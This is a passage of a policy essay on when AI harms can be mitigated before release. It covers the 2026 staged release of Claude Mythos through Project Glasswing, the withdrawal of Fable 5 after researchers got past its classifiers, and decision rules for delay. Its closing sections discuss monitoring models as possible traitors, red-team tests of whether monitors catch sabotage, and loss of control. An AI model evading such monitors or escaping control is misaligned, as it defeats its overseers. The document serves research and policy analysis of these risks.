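Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends that limit to almost 32 months, while doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after catching the other cheating, the limit falls to 11 months.

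These dates come from made-up payoffs, and Gan offers no evidence for the values placed on survival and control. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it follows from the growing stock of chips. The prospects are also worse for closely matched rivals. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be worthwhile if monitoring were as burdensome as originally assumed.

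Countries can make cooperation last longer. If the agreement also committed both to the same safety research, cooperation would become safer and more valuable, and in Gan's example it would last until about month 25. They could also limit the growth of computing power, one of the two inputs that most affect how long cooperation lasts. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres each may build. The cap would not restrict what the chips are used for, but inspectors would probably find a large new power supply easier to spot than a forbidden training run.

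## What happened when a company held back a model that finds software flaws?

A company can also hold back a dangerous system without waiting for an agreement. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose safeguards were not yet ready. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If premise 1 of the argument for speed applied to the harm criminals could do with such a model, holding it back should have achieved nothing.

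### Who received the model, and when

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

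Mythos Preview's lead over publicly available models lasted about three weeks. On April 30, Willison (2026) pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated attack on a company network, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences. In May, Schneier's (2026) *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well with more guidance from its user.

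On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in industries including power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. That forecast looks slow, since one rival already had such a model by April.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a range of dangerous behaviour, but the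 AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

In April, Anthropic called all existing safeguards insufficient, but it claimed only that mitigation was not possible yet. The public release came nine weeks later, a turnaround that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put at less than three months. In the last month, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

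### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

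Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. On June 27, Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this a fragile truce. By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

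Anthropic says that every model it tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the withdrawal removed very little danger, because anybody could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and the government's letter gave no details that would help outsiders judge the claim. The two sides also had no shared standard for how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

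The episode showed that a company can almost immediately withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls. In Gans's terms, the deployment was reversible, but not completely, because anyone who had already used the model to find a flaw still knew about it. The withdrawal also hurt defenders, because Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although the order did not affect the older Mythos Preview.

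A critique in Lawfare argues that an arbitrary process with unknown standards is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer, and that focusing on releases misses the risks of models that companies use internally. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that governments should be able to block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Amodei would tie that power to outside testing, limit it to four specific risks, and add protections against political favouritism.

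### The adaptation buffer

Staged access gives defenders time before everyone has the same tools. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability is widely available.

Toner argues that trying to permanently keep an AI ability from spreading would become more intrusive and less effective every year, because copying an ability soon becomes much cheaper, as it did with GPT-3. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

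Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer at either end, by delaying wide availability or by forecasting the capability sooner. They then have to use that time to prepare, and much of the work doesn't involve AI, such as teaching power grid operators what to expect and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. These are examples of what Bernardi and colleagues call proactive adaptation. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several new dangers arrive at once, and is much less hopeful about this approach when the danger is AI systems escaping human control.

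The table compares the buffer of 2026 with the time it takes to repair software.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Glasswing's announcement to the report that GPT-5.5 was comparable | 23 |
| Glasswing's announcement to the public release of Fable 5 | 63 |
| Average time to patch a serious open-source flaw that Mythos Preview found | 14 |
| Customary wait after a patch before publishing the flaw, so that users can update | about 45 |
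| Customary wait before publishing a flaw that has no patch | 90 |

If Anthropic reported a flaw on the first day and the maintainers patched it in two weeks, the customary wait for users to update would end on day 59, just before Fable 5 came out but five weeks after the report on GPT-5.5.

The buffer was probably longer than these dates suggest. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April 7, and the safeguards on the public models presumably kept many criminals from using those models' full abilities. Toner notes that openly available equivalents, which people can run without a company's safeguards, have tended to come months or years after the leading models.

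### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Repairs were also slower than the table suggests. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. The two-week average presumably counts only patched flaws, so the true figure is probably higher. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

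In November, the security company VulnCheck judged Glasswing harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software and only 217 fixes. Between early September and early November, the record had gained almost 12,000 suspected flaws and just 15 fixes.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked these numbers and found the criticism partly fair. The 217 fixes are those marked "fixed" in Anthropic's record. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports by then, so they had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. Many of the reports were probably only weeks old, so that share may rise. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data on software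 flaws and ended its post with an advertisement.

Some of the reports were also poor. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source project curl, spent hours in May checking five flaws that Mythos Preview had supposedly confirmed. He found that only one was real, and that it was of low severity. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl has published, the project rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Outside security firms, however, judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, and the firms reviewed only about a sixth of all findings.

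Careful checking seems to make a large difference. KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. The sample is tiny and KIberblick is assessing its own work, but the result fits Anthropic's view that human review limits the pace.

Companies that own their code can move faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Those flaws haven't necessarily been fixed. KIberblick also points out that Anthropic's dashboard doesn't include flaws that partners find and quietly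 patch in their own software.

### Was the harm mitigable after all?

The toy calculation with 100 flaws can show how much a head start is worth when repairs are slow. Let a be the chance that attackers find any given flaw, d the chance that defenders find it, and f the share of their discoveries that defenders fix. Attackers can then use, on average,

100 × a × (1 − d × f)

flaws. The table sets d at 0.9 and compares attackers who still have weak tools (a = 0.1) with attackers whose tools are as good as the defenders' (a = 0.9).

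| Share of discovered flaws that defenders fix | Usable flaws while attackers have weak tools | Usable flaws once attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 |
| 12% | 9 | 80 |
| 50% | 6 | 50 |
| 90% | 2 | 17 |

Keeping strong tools from attackers greatly reduces the danger while it lasts. How much protection remains once attackers catch up depends on f, the share of found flaws that defenders have fixed by then. If defenders have fixed 12% of the flaws they found, the head start has reduced the usable flaws only from 90 to 80. If they have fixed 90%, it has reduced them to 17.

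Premise 1 was therefore false for this harm, at least for some people. Mozilla's users were safer by May because Mozilla had the model first. Anthropic also built safeguards in two months that it had lacked in April. But the mitigation helped people who depend on software maintained by overworked volunteers much less, because most of the reported flaws were still unfixed in November. They mainly needed more people to check and repair code, not for an AI company to hold back its model for another month.

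Duplicate findings suggest that holding back the model becomes less useful over time. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's record rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If other defenders can find these flaws, attackers probably can too.

In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of vetted access to replace the choice between releasing a model to the public and releasing it to a few partners. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, Red Team Access adds authorised practice attacks, and Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards. The Hacker News reports results for Opus 5.5 on 50 test tasks. Without vetting, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and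 none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards.

This weakens the claim that nobody can separate attack from defence when both use the same skill. A company can separate them by choosing who uses the model, as long as its vetting works and nobody steals the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company still limits its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted organisations.

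### The case for releasing it in April

Supporters of fast deployment can argue that Glasswing equipped far too few defenders. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If that means 200,000, the roughly 200 partners Glasswing had by June were one in a thousand of them. The International Center for Law & Economics argues more broadly that, as models spread, hardening systems matters more than trying to control who can get the technology.

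The best evidence for this view comes from a weaker model. Within three weeks of launching a public tool for repairing code, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had patched over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the patching went faster than in the open-source work largely because companies were fixing their own code. A hospital supplier or a regional bank with its own programmers could presumably have fixed even more with Mythos Preview.

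But a general release in April would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders, before defenders had fixed anything. Attackers only have to find a flaw, while defenders also have to fix it and persuade people to install the fix. More searching would also have helped little where maintainers already had more reports than they could read. The 2,100 patches are therefore a better argument for giving everyone good defensive tools than for releasing the most dangerous model without safeguards.

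The delay also hurt defenders less than the number of partners suggests, because anyone left out of Glasswing could use GPT-5.5 by the end of April. For the same reason, it improved safety less than it would have if no rival had been close.

### Attacks and outages since April

Leaving aside break-ins by AI models during tests, there is little public evidence that attackers have used the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, about 0.5% of all flaws published in 2026, and knew of only two that attackers had used. VulnCheck thinks this suggests the danger was overstated. It may also mean that the programme worked, because defenders found these flaws first. The count leaves out the greater danger, flaws that attackers find first, because nobody will credit those to Anthropic.

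The number of newly published flaws has grown sharply. *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026) puts the peak at 5,461 in the week of October 12, more than double the year's weekly average. This isn't necessarily bad news, since a flaw has to become known before anybody can fix it. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) reports a more worrying figure from the journalist Nicole Perlroth. She says the average time before attackers exploit a flaw has fallen to minus seven days, meaning they typically strike before defenders have had any chance to respond. That average leaves out flaws that attackers never use.

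Hurried repairs can also do damage. Over six days in November, Microsoft's email failed, the US aviation authority grounded flights nationwide, several banks had disruptions, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was not under systemic attack. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that all the affected organisations denied being hacked, and that most of the failures came from an upgrade or a fix that went wrong.

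McAfee also cites a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA told Congress the outages came from attempts to fix flaws that AI models had found. If the report is right, a short buffer causes problems even when defenders use it, because they have less time to test each repair. But the evidence is second-hand, and large systems also failed during upgrades long before AI could find flaws in them.

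Real attacks have also continued. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists several from the final weeks of November, including breaches at the password manager 1Password and in a US Air Force computing system. Such a list can't show how many attackers used AI or which model they used.

### What a comparison would need

No one can test what would have happened if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general release in April 2026. Few attacks are known to have exploited the flaws Anthropic found, but that may be because restraint prevented a disaster or because there was none to prevent. The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability that was public by the end of April, and no known catastrophe followed. That is some evidence in favor of releasing Mythos Preview earlier. But Glasswing had already warned the industry and begun repairs by the time GPT-5.5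 became public, so the comparison can't show what an unannounced release would have done.

The programme gave the model to about 50 organisations from April and about 150 more from June, so researchers might learn something by comparing how many serious flaws attackers exploited in each group's software during the two months between. Anthropic didn't choose the groups at random, and the first group included some of the best-defended companies in the world, so researchers would have to compare each group with its own record from before April. They would also need the partners to disclose when they repaired each flaw and when customers installed the repair.

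## How can a decision-maker judge whether mitigation is still possible?

Before releasing a dangerous system, a company or government has to judge whether more time would produce a working safeguard. It may release the system because it wrongly believes the risk can't be mitigated, and cause a catastrophe that another year's work would have prevented. Or it may wait for a safeguard that never comes, so that people go without the system's benefits and still face the same danger in the end.

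### How likely does mitigation have to be?

An invented example shows how the two errors trade off. If mitigation is possible, a year's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If it isn't, the delay cuts nothing. A catastrophe would destroy everything at stake, and the delay costs 1% of that value in lost benefits. With p as the chance that mitigation is possible, waiting pays if

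p × 10% > 1%

so if p is above 10%. At a cost of 5%, p has to be above 50%. At a cost of 10% or more, waiting never pays, even if mitigation is certainly possible.

How sure a decision-maker must be that no safeguard exists before releasing a system depends on how much each error loses. If a year's delay reduces the value at stake by 1%, waiting in vain loses that 1%, while releasing a system that a year's work would have made safer loses a net 9%. Someone who is 80% sure that no safeguard exists should therefore still wait. If a year's delay reduces the value by 5%, each error loses 5%, and the same person should release the system.

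A loss of about 1% from a year's delay is realistic for a decision-maker who counts only people now alive, if the system could have saved everyone who died that year. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to just under 1% of the world's population each year. A decision-maker who also counts future generations would put the percentage far lower.

Delay can also add risk, for instance if criminals already have similar models or if a careless rival may launch first. This added risk, in percentage points, belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality. The table shows how likely mitigation must then be to justify waiting.

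| Cost of a year's delay | Delay adds no risk | Delay adds 2 points | Delay adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 21% | 51% |
| 1% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 5% | 50% | 70% | Never pays |

Even a nearly free delay needs better than even odds of success if it adds five points of risk.

The example covers a single year, but people who wait in vain usually do so by granting one more year several times. Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk by 20 points and, if one is possible, each year of research has a 50% chance of finding it. If mitigation is possible, the first year of research then cuts the risk by 10 points on average, as before. A decision-maker who starts out 50% confident that mitigation is possible should, by Bayes' rule, lower that to 33% after one fruitless year, 20% after two, 11% after three and 6% after four. If waiting loses 1% a year, it makes sense to give up after the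 fourth year, and if it loses 2%, after the second.

Failure is informative only if the research had a real chance of success. If each year's work had a 5% chance of finding a safeguard that exists, a fruitless year would lower confidence that one exists only from 50% to 49%. But a year of such research would cut the risk by only half a point on average, so it wouldn't justify a 1% loss. It might be sensible to spend much more on the research before deciding whether to wait for it.

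### Choices that people can't take back

Economists have shown why a permanent choice deserves extra caution, even from someone who doesn't mind taking risks. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the development of wild land whose future value nobody yet knows.

Suppose a dam in a canyon is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 60. It is worth 20 on average, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. If the true value will become clear within a year, a planner can wait and build only if the news is good. Waiting is then worth 50 on average, minus any loss from the delay. A planner who didn't expect to learn more would value waiting at no more than 20. The difference of 30 is the quasi-option value of leaving the canyon alone for now. It exists because building is irreversible and waiting leaves the planner free to build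 later.

The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. On the third condition, Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about AI, such as the results of laboratory tests, does arrive that way. But where people can learn about a harm only through use, they learn nothing by waiting. Gans's result applies instead, and faster adoption can be best if people can reverse it.

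Irreversibility can also be a reason not to wait. Deaths during a delay are permanent, and a careful developer may never regain a lead lost to a careless one. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A decision-maker therefore has to compare the permanent losses on both sides. For a model that runs only on its maker's servers, release is largely reversible, so the option value of holding it back is fairly small. It is much larger if anyone could download and keep the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

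### Too early to know, too late to change

Waiting for better information can make mitigation harder. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they know too little about its effects to say how. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

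Acemoglu and Lensman's example of language models in schools fits this pattern. A school can easily turn the models down now, but it may be unable to remove them by the time it knows how they affect learning.

In the invented example, p is a guess early on, when delay loses little. Later p is clearer, but the loss from stopping may have passed 10%, so stopping is no longer worthwhile even if mitigation would work. People who insist on certainty before acting can therefore make it too late to act. Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and preferring choices that are easy to correct.

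This problem is particularly hard for AI. Karnofsky (2024) writes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that a regulator concerned about AI and biological weapons would need to know which steps of production a model makes easier, for which weapons and which people, and by how much. Well-grounded answers may not be available until a model exists that clearly poses the danger, and by then the risk may already be serious. Karnofsky adds that mature risk management could take decades to develop, as it has in other industries.

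### What experts think mitigation would achieve

Hardly anyone has measured how far people can mitigate AI's harms, so much of the evidence is expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held from September to November 2025.

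From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated only those they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address these risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of them.

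| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Mitigation removes roughly 40% to 60% of the danger in these cases. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, only five did: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

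These answers contradict the claim that nothing can be done, but the remaining 5% to 12% is not an estimate of unmitigable harm, because pragmatic efforts exclude anything very expensive or politically difficult, such as a long halt to development. Saeri and colleagues described the scenario in only one sentence, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind. The biggest risks fell the most, perhaps because they are easier to mitigate or just because they started higher.

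The probabilities may well be too high. The panelists were AI risk specialists, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although they used a far stricter definition of catastrophe. If the experts overestimated by the same factor in both scenarios, the proportional fall is still informative. The survey also ended five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't reflect what people have since learned about AI and software flaws.

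Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which mitigations work, though they acknowledge that this matters. They suggest that a catastrophic risk nobody can effectively mitigate might call for restricted deployment, a moratorium on frontier development, or adaptation by society, but they don't suggest faster deployment.

An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts to judge 27 specific measures that AI developers could take. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. The highest-rated was reporting incidents and sharing security information, which 70% to 91% thought would be effective, depending on the risk. Risk assessments before deployment and outside audits were rated nearly as highly.

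The experts judged these steps assuming that the law required them, developers carried them out well, and competent regulators checked. The steps they favoured also mostly find danger rather than remove it. An audit that uncovers a dangerous ability makes people safer only if somebody can then fix the model or keep it from those who would misuse it. Uuk and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that people can find out whether a harm can be mitigated than that they can mitigate it.

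### Three rules for deciding

Few decision-makers could say whether p is 10% or 50%. Three well-known approaches try to manage without an exact figure.

The first comes from Google DeepMind and sorts risks by severity. For most of them, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a strategy of "observe and mitigate". A developer releases a technology in stages of growing scope, watches for harm through monitoring and incident reports, and then adds protections against the problems that occur. The paper argues that adding protections too early can backfire by reducing benefits without reducing harm. It gives the example of airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe.

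For harms that could significantly damage humanity, Shah and colleagues reject this strategy because observing the harm first would be unacceptable. They recommend precaution instead, as in the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation. They leave it to society to decide where severe harm begins, though human extinction clearly qualifies and a self-driving car crash clearly does not.

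They also put off addressing some risks, including the novel dangers of superintelligence, until there is better evidence about the abilities involved. They think this is reasonable because AI has rarely made big jumps in ability without a big increase in computing power or research. But small steps can still follow each other very quickly if AI speeds up its own development. They propose using AI to speed up safety research too, which works only if safety research becomes more productive along with everything else.

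The second approach is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises in advance to add certain protections or hold a model back if tests show that it has a certain dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, for instance, included a test of whether a model could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. Setting the trigger in advance guards against both errors. It makes a danger harder to dismiss once there is a product to sell, and the developer doesn't have to hold back models that show no sign of the ability.

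Most of these commitments are vague, but Karnofsky defends publishing them anyway and improving them quickly, as technology companies do with their products. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The main weakness of this approach is that a company can loosen a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company has learned something or given in. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy can be read either way.

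A developer may also reach the trigger before the promised protection exists. The commitment has then served as a warning, but unless it also requires the developer to stop, the developer still has to decide whether to wait or release.

Preset triggers suit some harms but not others. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends them where a harm could be urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, and advises developers to keep the ability to take over from the system, roll it back or shut it down. It recommends quick containment for harms that are urgent but local, and long-term monitoring and early adjustments for those that build up slowly across society, such as effects on jobs and schooling.

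Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour a third approach, resilience, which relies mainly on strengthening whatever an attacker would target. Bernardi and colleagues use the word in a related sense, for society's ability to keep adapting to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that efforts to stop dangerous abilities from spreading are brittle, because a society that relies on them has little else to protect it if a model leaks or training becomes much cheaper. Concentrating AI in a few companies also means that one flaw in a popular model can affect every product built on it.

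They developed the argument in a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It estimates that restrictions can keep a frontier ability from becoming widely available for a few months at most and, like Toner, argues that governments should use that time to build defences. Tougher restrictions would burden the companies that make useful tools more than the criminals who misuse them. The American government, for example, once tried to control encryption software but later had to retreat, and encryption then became the foundation of online banking and shopping.

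The essay also explains why governments neglect resilience. Restricting a company can take a single order, but resilience requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations to act, and the US federal government is bad at this kind of work. This is a serious problem for the approach, because a decision-maker releasing a model can't count on defences that nobody is building.

In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation based on these ideas. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They want a broad range of defences centred on resilience. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They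 also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, which would give some warning if society were about to change faster than they expect.

### Six questions to ask

The three approaches can be combined, since they deal with different parts of the problem. A decision-maker who hears that a harm cannot be mitigated could ask the following questions.

1. Mitigable by whom? The answer should cover governments, other companies and the owners of the systems under threat, as well as the developer.
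2. By when? The time a safeguard needs matters less than whether it will be ready before others have the same ability.
3. At what cost? This includes any danger that the delay adds. A narrower restriction, on one ability or one group of users, may cost far less than holding back the whole system.
4. Is the deployment reversible? Switching off a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it.
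5. What would change the answer? It helps to write down beforehand which results would justify release and which would justify giving up on a safeguard.
6. Who gains from saying "too late"?

The last question matters because the people who know most about a system often have a reason to release it. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for addressing the risks, but considered users and the public most vulnerable to them. A developer that wrongly declares a harm unmitigable therefore keeps the income from the product, while other people bear much of the damage.

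Some people also benefit from the answer "not yet." A leading company may welcome a delay that also holds back its rivals, and security firms can profit from alarm. Their claims may still be true, but they need support from people who don't stand to gain.

### Software attacks

The people who maintain software are best placed to mitigate attacks on it. Project Glasswing showed that companies can repair their own code within weeks, while volunteers who maintain open-source projects take much longer. Kapoor and Narayanan's second Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are also slow to defend their systems. It proposes AI-assisted testing of those systems and rewards for people who report flaws in them.

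Computer security offers some precedent for successful mitigation. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain kinds of flaw. Although attackers could freely use these tools, they became mainly defensive because defenders used them too and knew their own systems better. The change was rough at first, and teenagers brought down major websites. Language models may upset the balance again, and this time attackers may need less skill.

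Release is only partly reversible, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. These answers favour a short delay during which defenders get the model first. A comparable model becoming public would justify ending the delay, as would the share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed no longer rising. After either one, holding the model back mostly deprives defenders of a tool. Rivals with a similar model to sell have an interest in claiming too early that this point has been reached, so the developer should publish the repair figures.

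### Biological misuse

An attacker who gets instructions from a chatbot still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire skills that are hard to learn from text, and each step is a chance to intervene. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. They can also ask trusted experts to try to get round these controls using AI. All of this protects people whether or not the attacker uses AI, and much of it could begin immediately.

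Developers can also act. In Uuk and colleagues' survey, 84% of the experts agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Shah and colleagues write that removing the dangerous knowledge altogether has "so far remained elusive technically".

People disagree about how much danger AI adds. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a 2025 essay that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already widely available. International experts have since warned, in a statement cited by the World Internet Conference, that frontier models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse as they get better at tasks such as designing pathogens. Trials that compare novices working with and without a model could help settle this, and a developer could decide in advance how large a difference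 would count as dangerous.

A released pathogen is about as irreversible as a harm can be, so a decision-maker can't wait to observe the first attack before acting. But delay can lose little of a model's value, because a developer can restrict the dangerous biological abilities to vetted researchers and release the rest of the model. If that loses 0.1% of the value at stake instead of 1%, the threshold in the invented example falls from 10% to 1%. Someone who thinks biological misuse can't be mitigated would then need to be more than 99% sure of that before abandoning the restriction, unless the restriction itself added to the danger.

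That low threshold applies only until anyone can download an equally capable model. After that, most of the protection has to come from screening DNA orders.

### Loss of control

Resilience helps least against the danger of people losing control of an AI system, because a society can't easily prepare for an opponent that might find its way around the preparations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI, so they don't think drastic measures against this danger are needed. Their approach therefore gives little guidance to a decision-maker who doubts that forecast.

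Developers have two main ways to mitigate this harm. They can train a model to pursue the goals people intend, and they can limit the damage if that training fails. To limit the damage, Shah and colleagues recommend treating the model like an employee who might be a traitor, by restricting its access and monitoring it constantly. Developers can test these safeguards by having a team deliberately prompt or train a model to cause harm and checking whether the monitors catch it.

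A decision-maker can learn more from such tests than from general optimism or pessimism. Shah and colleagues describe four possible arguments that a model is safe. The model may be too weak to cause severe harm even if it tried, its overseers may be able to catch it, its training may have given it the right goals, or researchers may understand its inner workings well enough to certify it. In 2025 they considered the first argument adequate for existing models but said it might soon stop applying, and they thought researchers were still far from being able to make the last. If a developer can no longer make the first argument and can't yet make any of the others, it has no safeguard to rely on, whatever its schedule.

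No one knows how long better safeguards would take, so a calendar date is a poor basis for deciding when to proceed. A developer could instead commit to go no further until monitors catch a set share of sabotage attempts by a model at the next level of ability. To avoid waiting forever, it could also name the research results it expects along the way and the point at which their absence would mean the approach had failed.

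The losses are also harder to limit than with biology, because the abilities that make a system hard to control, such as planning and acting alone for long periods, also make it valuable. A developer can't simply remove them and sell the rest. If a year's delay loses 5% of the value at stake and adds two percentage points of risk, it is worthwhile only if mitigation is at least 70% likely to succeed. An earlier pause adds less risk, so a lower chance of success can justify it.

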